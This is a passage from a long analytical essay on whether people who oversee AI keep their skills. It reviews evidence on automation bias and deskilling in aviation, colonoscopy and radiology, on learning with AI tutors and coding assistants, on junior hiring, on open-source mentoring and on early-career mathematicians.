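People who oversee AI are in the same basic situation that Bainbridge described for pilots. How closely the effects will match is uncertain, because Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, found little research on automation bias in modern AI-driven workplaces.

An important difference between flying and overseeing AI is how much the task changes. Landing an airliner on instruments is much the same job from year to year, so pilots' old skills stay useful and they can rehearse the likely failures in a simulator. AI systems take on new kinds of work every few months, and nobody can build a simulator in advance for the mistakes they will make. AI can help design safer systems and clearer warnings, but an overseer still has to recognise when those designs are wrong.

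Aviation also does far more than most professions to maintain skills. The pilots in the Munich experiments had four simulator sessions a year, and regulators require pilots to have recent practice to fly on instruments. Few employers regularly test whether a programmer or lawyer can still work without AI. If airline pilots lose skills despite licences and regular tests, people in professions with neither could lose theirs faster, unless their daily work with AI still exercises the skills needed to check its output.

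Pilots also usually have an independent way to check the automation. In Skitka's experiment, anyone who doubted the aid could look at a gauge that was always right. A person reviewing an AI-written program may have only the program and some tests, which the same AI system may have written. Checking the program takes much longer than reading a gauge, so reviewers are probably more tempted to skip it.

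Finally, mistakes in flying tend to show quickly. A pilot who drifts off the approach path sees the needle move within seconds, and investigators publish detailed findings after a crash. A lawyer who overlooks a missing clause in an AI-drafted contract may not find out until a dispute years later, and may have approved hundreds of similar contracts by then. Airline accidents fell partly because people found and corrected flying errors, which is much harder to do when nobody knows an error has happened.

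## Whether doctors lose skills when AI assists them

Doctors have worked with AI for far less time than pilots have worked with autopilots, but colonoscopy is unusually well suited to measuring what happens to their skills. Some hospitals use AI in only some colonoscopies, so researchers can see how the same doctors perform without it.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera on a flexible tube through the patient's large bowel, then inspects the bowel wall on a screen while slowly pulling the tube back out. The main aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths (polyps) that can turn into cancer.

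An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the percentage of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The American Gastroenterological Association's *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate* describes a Dutch study with ten years of follow-up. The study suggests that even cancers diagnosed more than four years after a colonoscopy may come from polyps the doctor missed. Specialists had often attributed these cancers to new growths.

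The AI marks anything on the screen that looks like a polyp. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors using AI found adenomas in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% without it. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a survey of 124 endoscopists at US veterans' hospitals. About three-quarters said they used AI in more than 80% of their screening and follow-up colonoscopies, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much.

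### The fall in detection at four Polish centres

The best-known evidence of deskilling by medical AI comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025). They studied four Polish centres that began using an AI tool in late 2021 as part of a trial, with the tool on some days and off on others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its arrival, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

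Before the endoscopists began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). This was a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so the true fall could be much smaller or larger. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69). Only four endoscopists improved.

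The rate among the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate among the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. The women's results account for about two thirds of the overall shortfall. The women also started much higher, so their fall may partly be a return to normal after an unusually good three months. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility about the two centres that started with the highest rates and fell furthest.

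The doctors found about six advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per 100 colonoscopies in both periods. They found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. Advanced adenomas and cancers are too rare for these counts to rule out a real loss of skill, but the counts don't suggest that doctors had begun to miss the most dangerous growths.

A less noticed result is that doctors using AI at these centres found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than they found on days without it but less than the 28.4% they had found before it was introduced. The drop from 28.4% could be due to chance. Still, the results show no sign that patients gained anything in exchange for the doctors' weaker unaided performance, although Appiah defends deskilling on the grounds that a doctor and an AI together can do better than the doctor did alone.

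Budzyń and colleagues also think the randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI. The trials compare AI-assisted examinations with unaided ones, and doctors may do worse on the unaided ones if they have been using AI. Zhou replies that this depends on whether the doctors in a trial's unaided group had used AI before, which somebody would have to check for each trial.

### Other explanations for the Polish result

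Nobody randomly assigned patients to the periods before and after the AI arrived, so other changes in those months could have lowered the detection rate. The most obvious possible cause is a heavier workload. The four centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the spare capacity to take patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the doctors may have been tired or short of time.

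The results fit this explanation quite well. Detection in the busier period was below its original level both with and without AI, which is what we would expect if everyone was rushing and the AI made up part of the loss. Deskilling could produce the same pattern if doctors had become less watchful in general. Data on how long they took to withdraw the camera would help show whether they rushed, but the study has none.

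Differences between the earlier and later patients are a weaker explanation. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers detection, but more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for such differences barely changed the odds ratio, from 0.70 to 0.69. Zhou still expects that some differences remain, and the reason for the examination was missing from the records of more than a third of the patients.

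Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may just have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suppose that doctors who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when AI helped them look for polyps.

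Reduced attention makes it harder to tell lost skill from automation bias by testing people with the AI switched off, which is the usual method. A doctor who is used to waiting for the AI to mark a polyp may keep waiting when it is off. They would then do badly on the test even if they could still recognise every polyp they looked at properly. Casner's study of airline pilots had a similar problem, since pilots whose minds wandered also made more navigation errors.

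In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the result more favourably, as skill reallocation. When AI reliably spots polyps, a doctor may put less effort into spotting them and more into exposing every fold of the bowel and judging which growths matter. They consider this dangerous only if hospitals let doctors lose the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish study did not measure whether the doctors had got better at anything else, so the benefit is still hypothetical.

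In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov raise the opposite possibility, that the study missed part of the harm because its detection rate left out sessile serrated lesions, a kind of precancerous growth that looks quite different from an ordinary adenoma. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that the loss could be greater for these growths because finding them takes more mental effort. They also call their study "hypothesis-generating" and say that trials must now establish whether the effect is real. People who cite the result are often less cautious and treat the drop from 28.4% to 22.4% as a measurement of lost skill.

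### Contrary evidence from Japan and Norway

A longer study from Japan found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years after it put AI in half of its examination rooms. The study matched 2,356 colonoscopies done with AI to 2,356 done without it on similar patients, and tracked adenoma detection over time. According to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists did the examinations. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived kept improving on their unaided examinations, while those who started below 25% showed no significant change.

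The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this "a reassuring signal" and contrasted it with the Polish result, which it said was worst among less experienced endoscopists. But all 19 Polish doctors were highly experienced, so inexperience cannot be why the studies disagree.

The editorial's other cautions are sounder. The study covered a single centre, its team included people who had developed the AI system, and it did not look at beginners. It also had no comparison group of doctors who had never used AI. Doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, and the better detectors might have improved more without AI.

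Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, found in the same data that doctors detected 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the equally large group with it. They suggest that the AI may distract doctors by drawing attention to trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues answer that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so doctors would hardly have needed AI to see them. They think the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching did not capture. This is plausible, but it also weakens their own study, because unmeasured differences between patients could have hidden a decline.

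The most informative study since then is a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). In it, 13 endoscopists worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, doing 5,013 colonoscopies in total. The trial counted patients in whom the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, because this doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

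Among the six experienced endoscopists, the rate was 28.3% before they used AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after they stopped. Three did better in the last phase than in the first, and three did worse. This is good evidence against a large, lasting loss, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. The odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). At the lower end of that interval, the rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a fall as the one in Poland.

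Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations during a period when they still used AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Both results could be correct if regular AI use lowers doctors' unaided performance but they recover once they stop using it. The Norwegian figures also average each doctor's results over the whole final phase, so they might not show a poor first few weeks.

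A temporary effect would be much less serious for the long-term supply of skilled doctors, because a hospital could restore their performance by taking the AI away for a while. But that recovery would come too slowly to help much in an emergency. If the AI suddenly fails at a hospital that uses it for most patients, the doctors will be in the same position as the Polish endoscopists, not the Norwegian ones.

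### Wrong advice in breast screening and diagnosis

In other specialties, the evidence of harm is about what doctors do when the AI is on and makes a mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several experiments on this. In one, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

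| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct, so a hospital that looked only at its routine results would see little difference between a novice and an expert. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still less than half the time. Expertise therefore gives some protection against a machine's mistakes. The share of wrong suggestions was far higher than in real AI tools, and no patient's health was at stake, so these figures don't show how often radiologists err in ordinary practice.

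AI can also mislead by failing to flag a problem. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. As in Skitka's flight experiment, people given an aid often missed what it had not flagged.

Chatbots pose a similar risk, because a doctor may need to repeat most of the reasoning to check a fluent diagnosis. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of training in AI use worked through six written cases with help from a language model. Those given advice with serious errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those given the model's ordinary advice. The training did not prevent this harm. It may have reduced it, but the trial could not show this because it had no untrained doctors for comparison.

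These experiments did not test doctors before and after months of using AI, so none shows that anyone lost a skill. In another experiment Sánchez describes, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they believed it came from a human expert, so the problem is not specific to machines. Sánchez, who searched four databases in July and August 2026, lists the Polish study as the only direct evidence on whether doctors keep their unaided skill. The search missed or excluded the Japanese and Norwegian studies, but those are also about colonoscopy. Whether doctors in other specialties suffer a lasting loss of skill is still almost entirely unknown.

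AI can also improve care overall even if automation bias causes some mistakes. In a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women, AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which include those that screening missed, were no more common with AI. But reading less also gives radiologists much less practice, which could weaken their skills over ten or twenty years, a longer period than the trial covered.

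### Trainees who learn with AI

Experienced doctors at least learned their skills before AI arrived. Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees who rely on AI to mark polyps will never learn to search as systematically as the best endoscopists do. An editorial described in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that trainees could come to depend on AI, and that it could hide their lack of skill until they have to work without it.

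AI helps less experienced doctors while they are using it. Seven doctors in the Norwegian trial had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. They found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients without AI and 39.5% with it. A randomised trial, *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, also found that AI helped junior endoscopists, although the extra adenomas found across all the doctors were mainly tiny.

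Using the AI did not seem to teach the seven Norwegian doctors much. When they stopped using it, their rate was 36.3%, but adjusted for which doctor did each examination, it was about the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03). Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last. They also found no sign of harm, but three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, which makes a modest gain or loss hard to detect.

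It is also unclear how these doctors would have performed without AI. On average, their final phase came about 17 months after their first, and trainees might normally improve in that time. If they do, an unchanged rate could mean that AI held back their learning. But another study cited by Pedersen and colleagues found that trainees' detection rates levelled off after about 300 colonoscopies, in which case one would expect no change. A retrospective study by Orzeszko and colleagues reports that using AI in initial training improved trainees' later colonoscopies.

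Older doctors worried about their successors' skills before AI. In Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls fearing that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open a patient's abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons have less need for that skill because better technology lets them deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

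The same could happen in colonoscopy if AI comes to miss so little that a doctor's checking adds nothing. Until then, trainees are learning to supervise a system whose mistakes they may be less able to catch than their teachers are. In the mammogram experiment, the least experienced radiologists were less able to catch the AI's mistakes than their more experienced colleagues.

### A trial that could settle the question

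Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and another without it, in random order. This would deal with the workload problem, since a busy winter would affect both conditions. But a crossover trial works best when the effect of the first period wears off before the second begins. If AI caused a lasting loss of skill, doctors who started with it would still have that loss during their period without it.

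To detect a lasting loss, researchers should instead assign endoscopists at random to two groups for a year or more. One group would use AI for most patients and the other would never use it, but both would have similar patients and equally full schedules. Everyone would do some unaided colonoscopies at the start, during the year and for several months after the first group stopped using AI. The researchers would record how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera and count serrated lesions as well as adenomas. Trainees would need separate groups, because the question for them is how much they learn.

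The same doctors should also look for polyps in recorded colonoscopies where the researchers already know what is there, so that everyone faces the same cases. In half of these tests, the researchers would warn the doctors that the recording contains polyps that are easy to miss. If doctors who had used AI did worse than those who hadn't without the warning, but equally well with it, the problem would be attention. If they did worse with or without the warning, and recovered only after weeks of unaided practice, they would have lost skill.

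For the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one, each group would need about 825 unaided colonoscopies at each stage. Because results from the same doctor tend to be alike, the real number would be higher, and the trial would need many more than 19 doctors. This is still feasible, given that four Polish centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in three months. The hardest part may be finding endoscopists willing to go without AI for a year, now that so many use it for most of their patients.

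## Whether newcomers still become experts

Even if today's doctors and programmers keep all their skills, they will eventually retire. Their fields will then have competent evaluators only if newcomers have become experts, which requires that newcomers get work and learn from it. Researchers have run many experiments on learning with AI. There is less evidence on access to work, and it is harder to interpret.

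### Practising with AI and performing without it

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. One group practised without AI, another could use GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window, and a third could use GPT-4 instructed to give hints instead of solutions. During practice, the chat group's grades were 48% higher than those of the group without AI, and the hint group's were 127% higher. All three groups then took an exam without AI. The chat group's grades were 17% lower than those of the group that had practised without AI, equivalent to a drop from 60 marks to about 50. The hint group did about as well as the group that had practised without AI.

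Bastani and colleagues think students used the open chatbot as a "crutch". According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, the chatbot answered correctly only about half the time, and students often just asked it for the answer. Some of the harm may therefore have come from wrong solutions, especially as the researchers had given the hint-based tutor the right ones. Today's models would rarely get school mathematics wrong, which would remove one source of harm but also give students less reason to think for themselves.

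Students in the hint group learned no more than classmates who had practised alone, even though they did more than twice as well in practice. People usually cite this group as good news because its students came to no measurable harm. But students with AI also overestimated how much they had learned, Knowledge at Wharton reports, and a student who feels ready for an exam has little reason to practise more.

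In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar test on people much closer to the job of overseeing AI. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. One was a timer that kept counting while other functions ran, and the other fetched records and handled missing ones. Half had access to a chatbot that could write both programs in full.

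Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It tested concepts, reading code and finding errors, but not writing code, which Shen and Tamkin expect to matter less as AI does more of it. The programmers who had used AI averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. Those with AI had finished the task only about two minutes sooner, a difference that Anthropic notes could be chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them alone.

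Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the chatbot.

| Use of the chatbot | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |
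| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, almost the same as the programmers without AI (67%), and the other 12 averaged about 33%. The programmers with AI chose how to use it, so these scores don't show that AI is harmless to people who ask for explanations. If the more able or motivated programmers chose to ask questions, they would probably have scored above 67% without a chatbot, and AI may have lowered their scores a little too.

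The quiz came right after the task, so it did not measure what participants remembered a month later. Shen and Tamkin also told participants to finish as fast as they could, which encourages people to hand the work to the AI, though many employers give the same instruction. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to reduce learning more, because users need to ask an agent fewer questions and so think less.

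Unaided practice may be hard to enforce. In their first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After more explicit warnings, about 25% still did.

### Why some learners gain

Other trials have found that people learn more with AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews some results that show AI helping learning and others that show it hurting. Contractor and Reyes tested 211 people under supervision and found that access to an assistant raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, with most of the gain remaining a week later. The gain went mainly to people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI system assessed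 and coached them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations. But when Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

Customer-service staff also seem to have kept some of what AI taught them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a call centre where an AI assistant helped staff resolve about 15% more problems, with the largest gains among novices. Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that when the assistant broke down, staff who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before it arrived. Staff can learn good replies from examples because the replies are short, and the customer's reaction shows at once whether a reply worked. Novices who draft contracts or write computer programs have much less to imitate and wait much longer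 to find out whether their work is good.

Patent lawyers are a harder and more relevant case. In an experiment by Autor and colleagues that Yao describes, practising lawyers used AI for three months and then did a task without it. Only the senior lawyers did better than lawyers who had not had AI. Junior lawyers were no better on average, but more of them did well and more did badly. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. If so, average performance can be a poor guide to the future supply of experts, because a firm could end up with as many good lawyers as before and more who had never learned to draft. The firm would have trouble telling the two groups apart while both had AI.

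Fan also describes trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants in total. AI help improved people's performance while they had it, but lowered their later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The loss was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

The trials tested different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. In Turkey, the researchers set up one of the two tutors to withhold solutions. Contractor and Reyes, like Liu and colleagues, let people use an assistant however they chose, so their averages combine people who asked for explanations or hints with people who took ready-made answers. Yao cites a similar difference in two large trials in Chinese classrooms, where smartphones lowered pupils' performance when pupils used them freely and raised it when teachers guided their use.

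How much AI helps learners also depends on what they would have had without it. A pupil who would otherwise have no one to ask has more to gain from an AI tutor than a university student with a lecturer, classmates and a good textbook. So a trainee who swaps an hour with an experienced colleague for an hour with a chatbot could learn less, even if the chatbot is good.

The most consistent pattern is that people learn when they do the thinking themselves. Psychologists have long known that practice that feels difficult, such as recalling a fact or finding one's own mistake, often teaches more than easier practice. An assistant that removes the difficulty can therefore prevent learning. But Fan notes that no trial in the review randomly assigned people to think more or less. The trials assigned tools, and a student can use a hint passively or check a ready-made answer carefully.

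Learners also need some direct guidance. Alsaiari and colleagues varied the AI feedback that 329 students received over a semester. Students who got direct advice had about three times the odds of revising their work as those who got only prompts to reflect. Many novices did not know what to do with the prompts.

Two widely reported studies add little to these trials. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) recorded brain activity in 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. In the fourth and most informative session, 18 of them returned and swapped conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote unaided, and their brain connectivity was weaker than that of people who had written unaided from the start. But the comparison group had already practised unaided writing for three sessions, and the groups were very small.

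Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025), a survey of 666 people, found that heavier users of AI did worse on measures of critical thinking. AI use could have caused the lower scores, or people who find reasoning hard may turn to AI more. Younger people in the survey used AI more and scored lower, so differences between age groups could explain part of the link.

### Trained users and people still in training

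AI companies publish figures on millions of conversations, but Fan argues that these mostly show professionals using skills they already have, which Fan calls the stock of expertise. The figures show much less about formation, the process by which people acquire skills. The same person can use existing skills while learning new ones, as the 52 programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment did when they brought years of experience to an unfamiliar library.

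Fan defines the missing quantity as a change in unaided ability:

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

K₀ is what a person can do without AI at the start, and K₁ is what the same person can do without AI after a period of using it, including on new problems and after a delay. ΔK is the change from K₀ to K₁. Company data record the tasks people bring and the output they get, both of which can improve while ΔK is zero or negative, as happened in the Turkish trial. Experiments measure ΔK, but only in narrow settings and with at most about a thousand people at a time. Fan therefore concludes only that current measurements could not detect an erosion of skills across the population, not that AI is causing one.

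The same data also show that students have many chances to skip the thinking. About one in eight conversations on the assistant platform Fan examined involve coursework. In an analysis of 574,740 student conversations, nearly half were "direct", meaning the student gave an instruction and took the result with little discussion. Students handed over creating and analysing far more often than simpler work such as recalling facts. Earlier tools mostly took over the simpler work, and schools could respond by teaching the rest.

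Some learning websites have built-in tests, which let researchers compare students' practice with their skill. Rismanchian and colleagues examined 3.2 million interactions on one such site. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the kinds of problems AI could do. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests but fell on supervised tests of what they had retained. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, and other things changed in the same years, but this pattern is what one would expect if AI was doing some of their practice for them.

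### The most ambitious programmers

Most of these studies concern ordinary students or workers, while specialist auditors of AI are likely to come from the top few per cent. Yao studied a group much closer to that level, using records from 2018 to 2025 for 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people practise programming and compete. Yao linked some users to two elite contests, the International Olympiad in Informatics for school students and the International Collegiate Programming Contest for university students. Both forbid AI and supervise contestants in person.

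Codeforces does not record who uses AI, so Yao looked for indirect signs of AI use. Someone who pastes in AI-written code should solve more problems on the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem and make fewer quick corrections. This pattern became more common among users who joined in later years, although the timing of the change did not closely match the release dates of particular AI tools.

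Among users who had not reached the elite contests, those with a stronger AI-like pattern improved more slowly after ChatGPT's release. A pattern one standard deviation stronger went with about 18 fewer rating points gained, or 6% of the average gain over the period. Among users who had reached the contests, the link was smaller and could have been due to chance. Among recent entrants who made it to the university contest, those whose practice had shifted further towards the pattern tended to be on higher-scoring teams, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

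Yao thinks some people use AI to replace practice while others use it to practise better, and only the second group gets through contests without AI. Another explanation is that the pattern has nothing to do with AI, since strong programmers also get things right first time and have less room to improve. But that should apply equally to people who joined before AI tools existed, and among them Yao found almost no difference between contestants and other users. The difference was largest among the newest users.

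This is mildly reassuring about the best young programmers. A 6% slower gain is small, and they may be learning as well as ever. But the contests include only people who have already learned to program well. If more people replace practice with AI, fewer may reach that level, and Yao's comparison of those who qualify would not show it. The number of contestants would not fall either, because the contests always fill a fixed number of places.

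People still become very good at chess, though computers have been far better at it for decades. Yao cites research by Gaessler and Piezunka, who found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. But players have to keep thinking when the computer is their opponent, and every serious tournament bans computer help. Programmers in offices rarely use AI as an opponent or have to work without it.

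### Entry-level jobs

Newcomers cannot learn from work they are not given. The Brookings essays argued that firms using AI now hire fewer juniors, and Fan cites two studies that support this. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from a large American payroll company. The first version of their study, from August 2025, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger compared American firms that had advertised for staff to bring in generative AI with firms that had not. Junior employment fell at the adopters, mainly because they hired fewer people rather than dismissed more.

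The timing allows other explanations. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, just after technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. A change in American tax law that year also made it more expensive to employ software developers. All three would have reduced hiring in the same occupations that AI affects most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues dealt with part of this by comparing occupations within the same firm, so a shock that hits the whole firm equally cannot explain their result. But a firm that needs to save money may stop hiring junior programmers before it stops hiring junior sales staff, with or without AI. The comparison between firms has a similar weakness, because companies that rush to adopt AI may also be the ones that hired too many people in 2021.

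If AI is the main cause, junior hiring should stay low in exposed occupations as the effects of 2022 fade, and should fall in other occupations as AI learns to do them. How much this reduces the later supply of experts depends on who no longer enters these occupations. Losing 13% of entrants at random would eventually mean about 13% fewer experts. The loss would be smaller if firms mostly turn away the weakest applicants, and larger if promising people see fewer openings and choose another career.

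The work is changing for newcomers who do get hired. For *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), Bastos and Ribeiro interviewed 13 interns and junior programmers in Brazil. Juniors used to start with routine database work, scripts and small repairs to existing code, all of which AI now does well. Employers increasingly want newcomers to review AI output and make design decisions, which used to be senior work. Some teams set deadlines on the assumption that everyone uses AI.

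The juniors mostly decided whether to use AI based on whether they thought they could check the result. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do". This rule is sensible, but it relies on skills that newcomers must first acquire. Bastos and Ribeiro call this the formative paradox: employers want critical judgement from newcomers just as AI makes it harder to develop. They found their 13 participants largely through personal contacts, and people may describe their own habits too favourably, just as the Turkish students did not notice how little they had learned.

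### Mentoring in open-source software

Newcomers need both work to do and someone experienced to comment on it. Open-source software, whose code anyone may read and improve, has an unusually visible system for this. Since 2005, Google Summer of Code has paid newcomers to work under mentors on projects in more than 1,000 organisations. Some participants later become mentors themselves.

Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mentorship, Interrupted* that a piece of code no longer shows what its author understands. They read a mentorship programme's private mailing list for mentors and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators. One mentor had chosen an applicant with a convincing proposal, then found that the person could not use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Another asked newcomers why they had made a change and received an AI-written answer. The same mentor described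 newcomers submitting 5,000 lines of code and expecting a full review within two days.

Mentors responded by checking more, which took time they would otherwise have spent teaching. They interviewed applicants, looked for signs of AI use and argued about whether to fail people who broke the rules. One organisation left the programme because it could not keep up.

Some of the lost teaching was the kind that Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggests matters most. One mentor recalled that the hard work of debugging alongside a newcomer "helped me grow along with my contributor". By contrast, a newcomer told another mentor that they would send no more code until the usage limit on an AI tool reset.

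AI made mentoring easier in other ways. It gave newcomers instant comments on their code, helped one mentor prepare introductory material, and wrote summaries that another would have struggled to find time for. One mentor also thought newcomers who used AI asked more nuanced questions.

The study relies on mentors' impressions. Xing and colleagues did not interview any newcomers or test what they had learned, and people with complaints are more likely to write to a mailing list. The evidence about the mentors' workload is stronger because they could observe it directly. An employer could pay for more hours to cover the extra work, but open-source mentors are mostly volunteers and can stop mentoring.

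### Young mathematicians in 2026

These problems all arise in mathematics, where AI has recently advanced further than in almost any other field and can clearly do expert work. In 2026, AI systems solved a series of famous open problems. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that a model can produce a decent new result within an hour, with little or no human help.

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September 2026. Tao (2026), one of the 25, invited others to sign, and more than 7,000 people did so within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

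In the declaration, the medallists accept that AI can now solve important open problems. They object that AI companies treat solved problems as a measure of progress, whereas for mathematicians a solution is a means to understanding. Normally, whoever solves a famous problem has found a new idea, and other mathematicians then spend years explaining and simplifying it until students can learn it from a textbook. According to a Chinese news report, 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), the medallists also argue that mathematicians set students problems largely to develop the abilities they will need for research. They warn that if nobody takes up and develops the ideas in AI's solutions, the chain by which mathematicians pass on knowledge could break.

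Students can still learn from problems that AI has solved, just as undergraduates have always learned from exercises with known answers. But for doctoral students, working on an open problem both taught them research and led to a publication that helped them get a job. AI removes much of the second benefit. A student who spends two months on a problem as training now risks having nothing to publish, while a classmate who uses AI publishes more.

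The best evidence on how young mathematicians are responding to AI is *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), which surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October 2026. Among respondents, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

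That figure is easy to misread. It counts someone whose chance of staying had slipped from 90% to 85% the same as someone about to leave. The survey was about AI, but respondents were not asked what had caused the change. The survey spread through departmental mailing lists, word of mouth and group chats, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Brandenberger and colleagues call it an informal temperature check. But almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems, so the mood may have worsened since.

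In their written answers, respondents described the effects that the experiments measured. One found that each time they asked AI to explain a difficult argument in a paper, it became harder to work through the next one alone. Another got stuck less often with AI's suggestions but had missed some obvious observations, because "If you're given 5 ideas, it's hard to keep looking for a 6th". A third compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountains. Every plank is solid, but someone who has never climbed through the valley does not know why the bridge had to be there.

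Others had gained. Some could understand papers much faster because they no longer had to wait to meet with their supervisor. One had more time for the larger structure of an argument, but expected AI to take over that work within a year or two.

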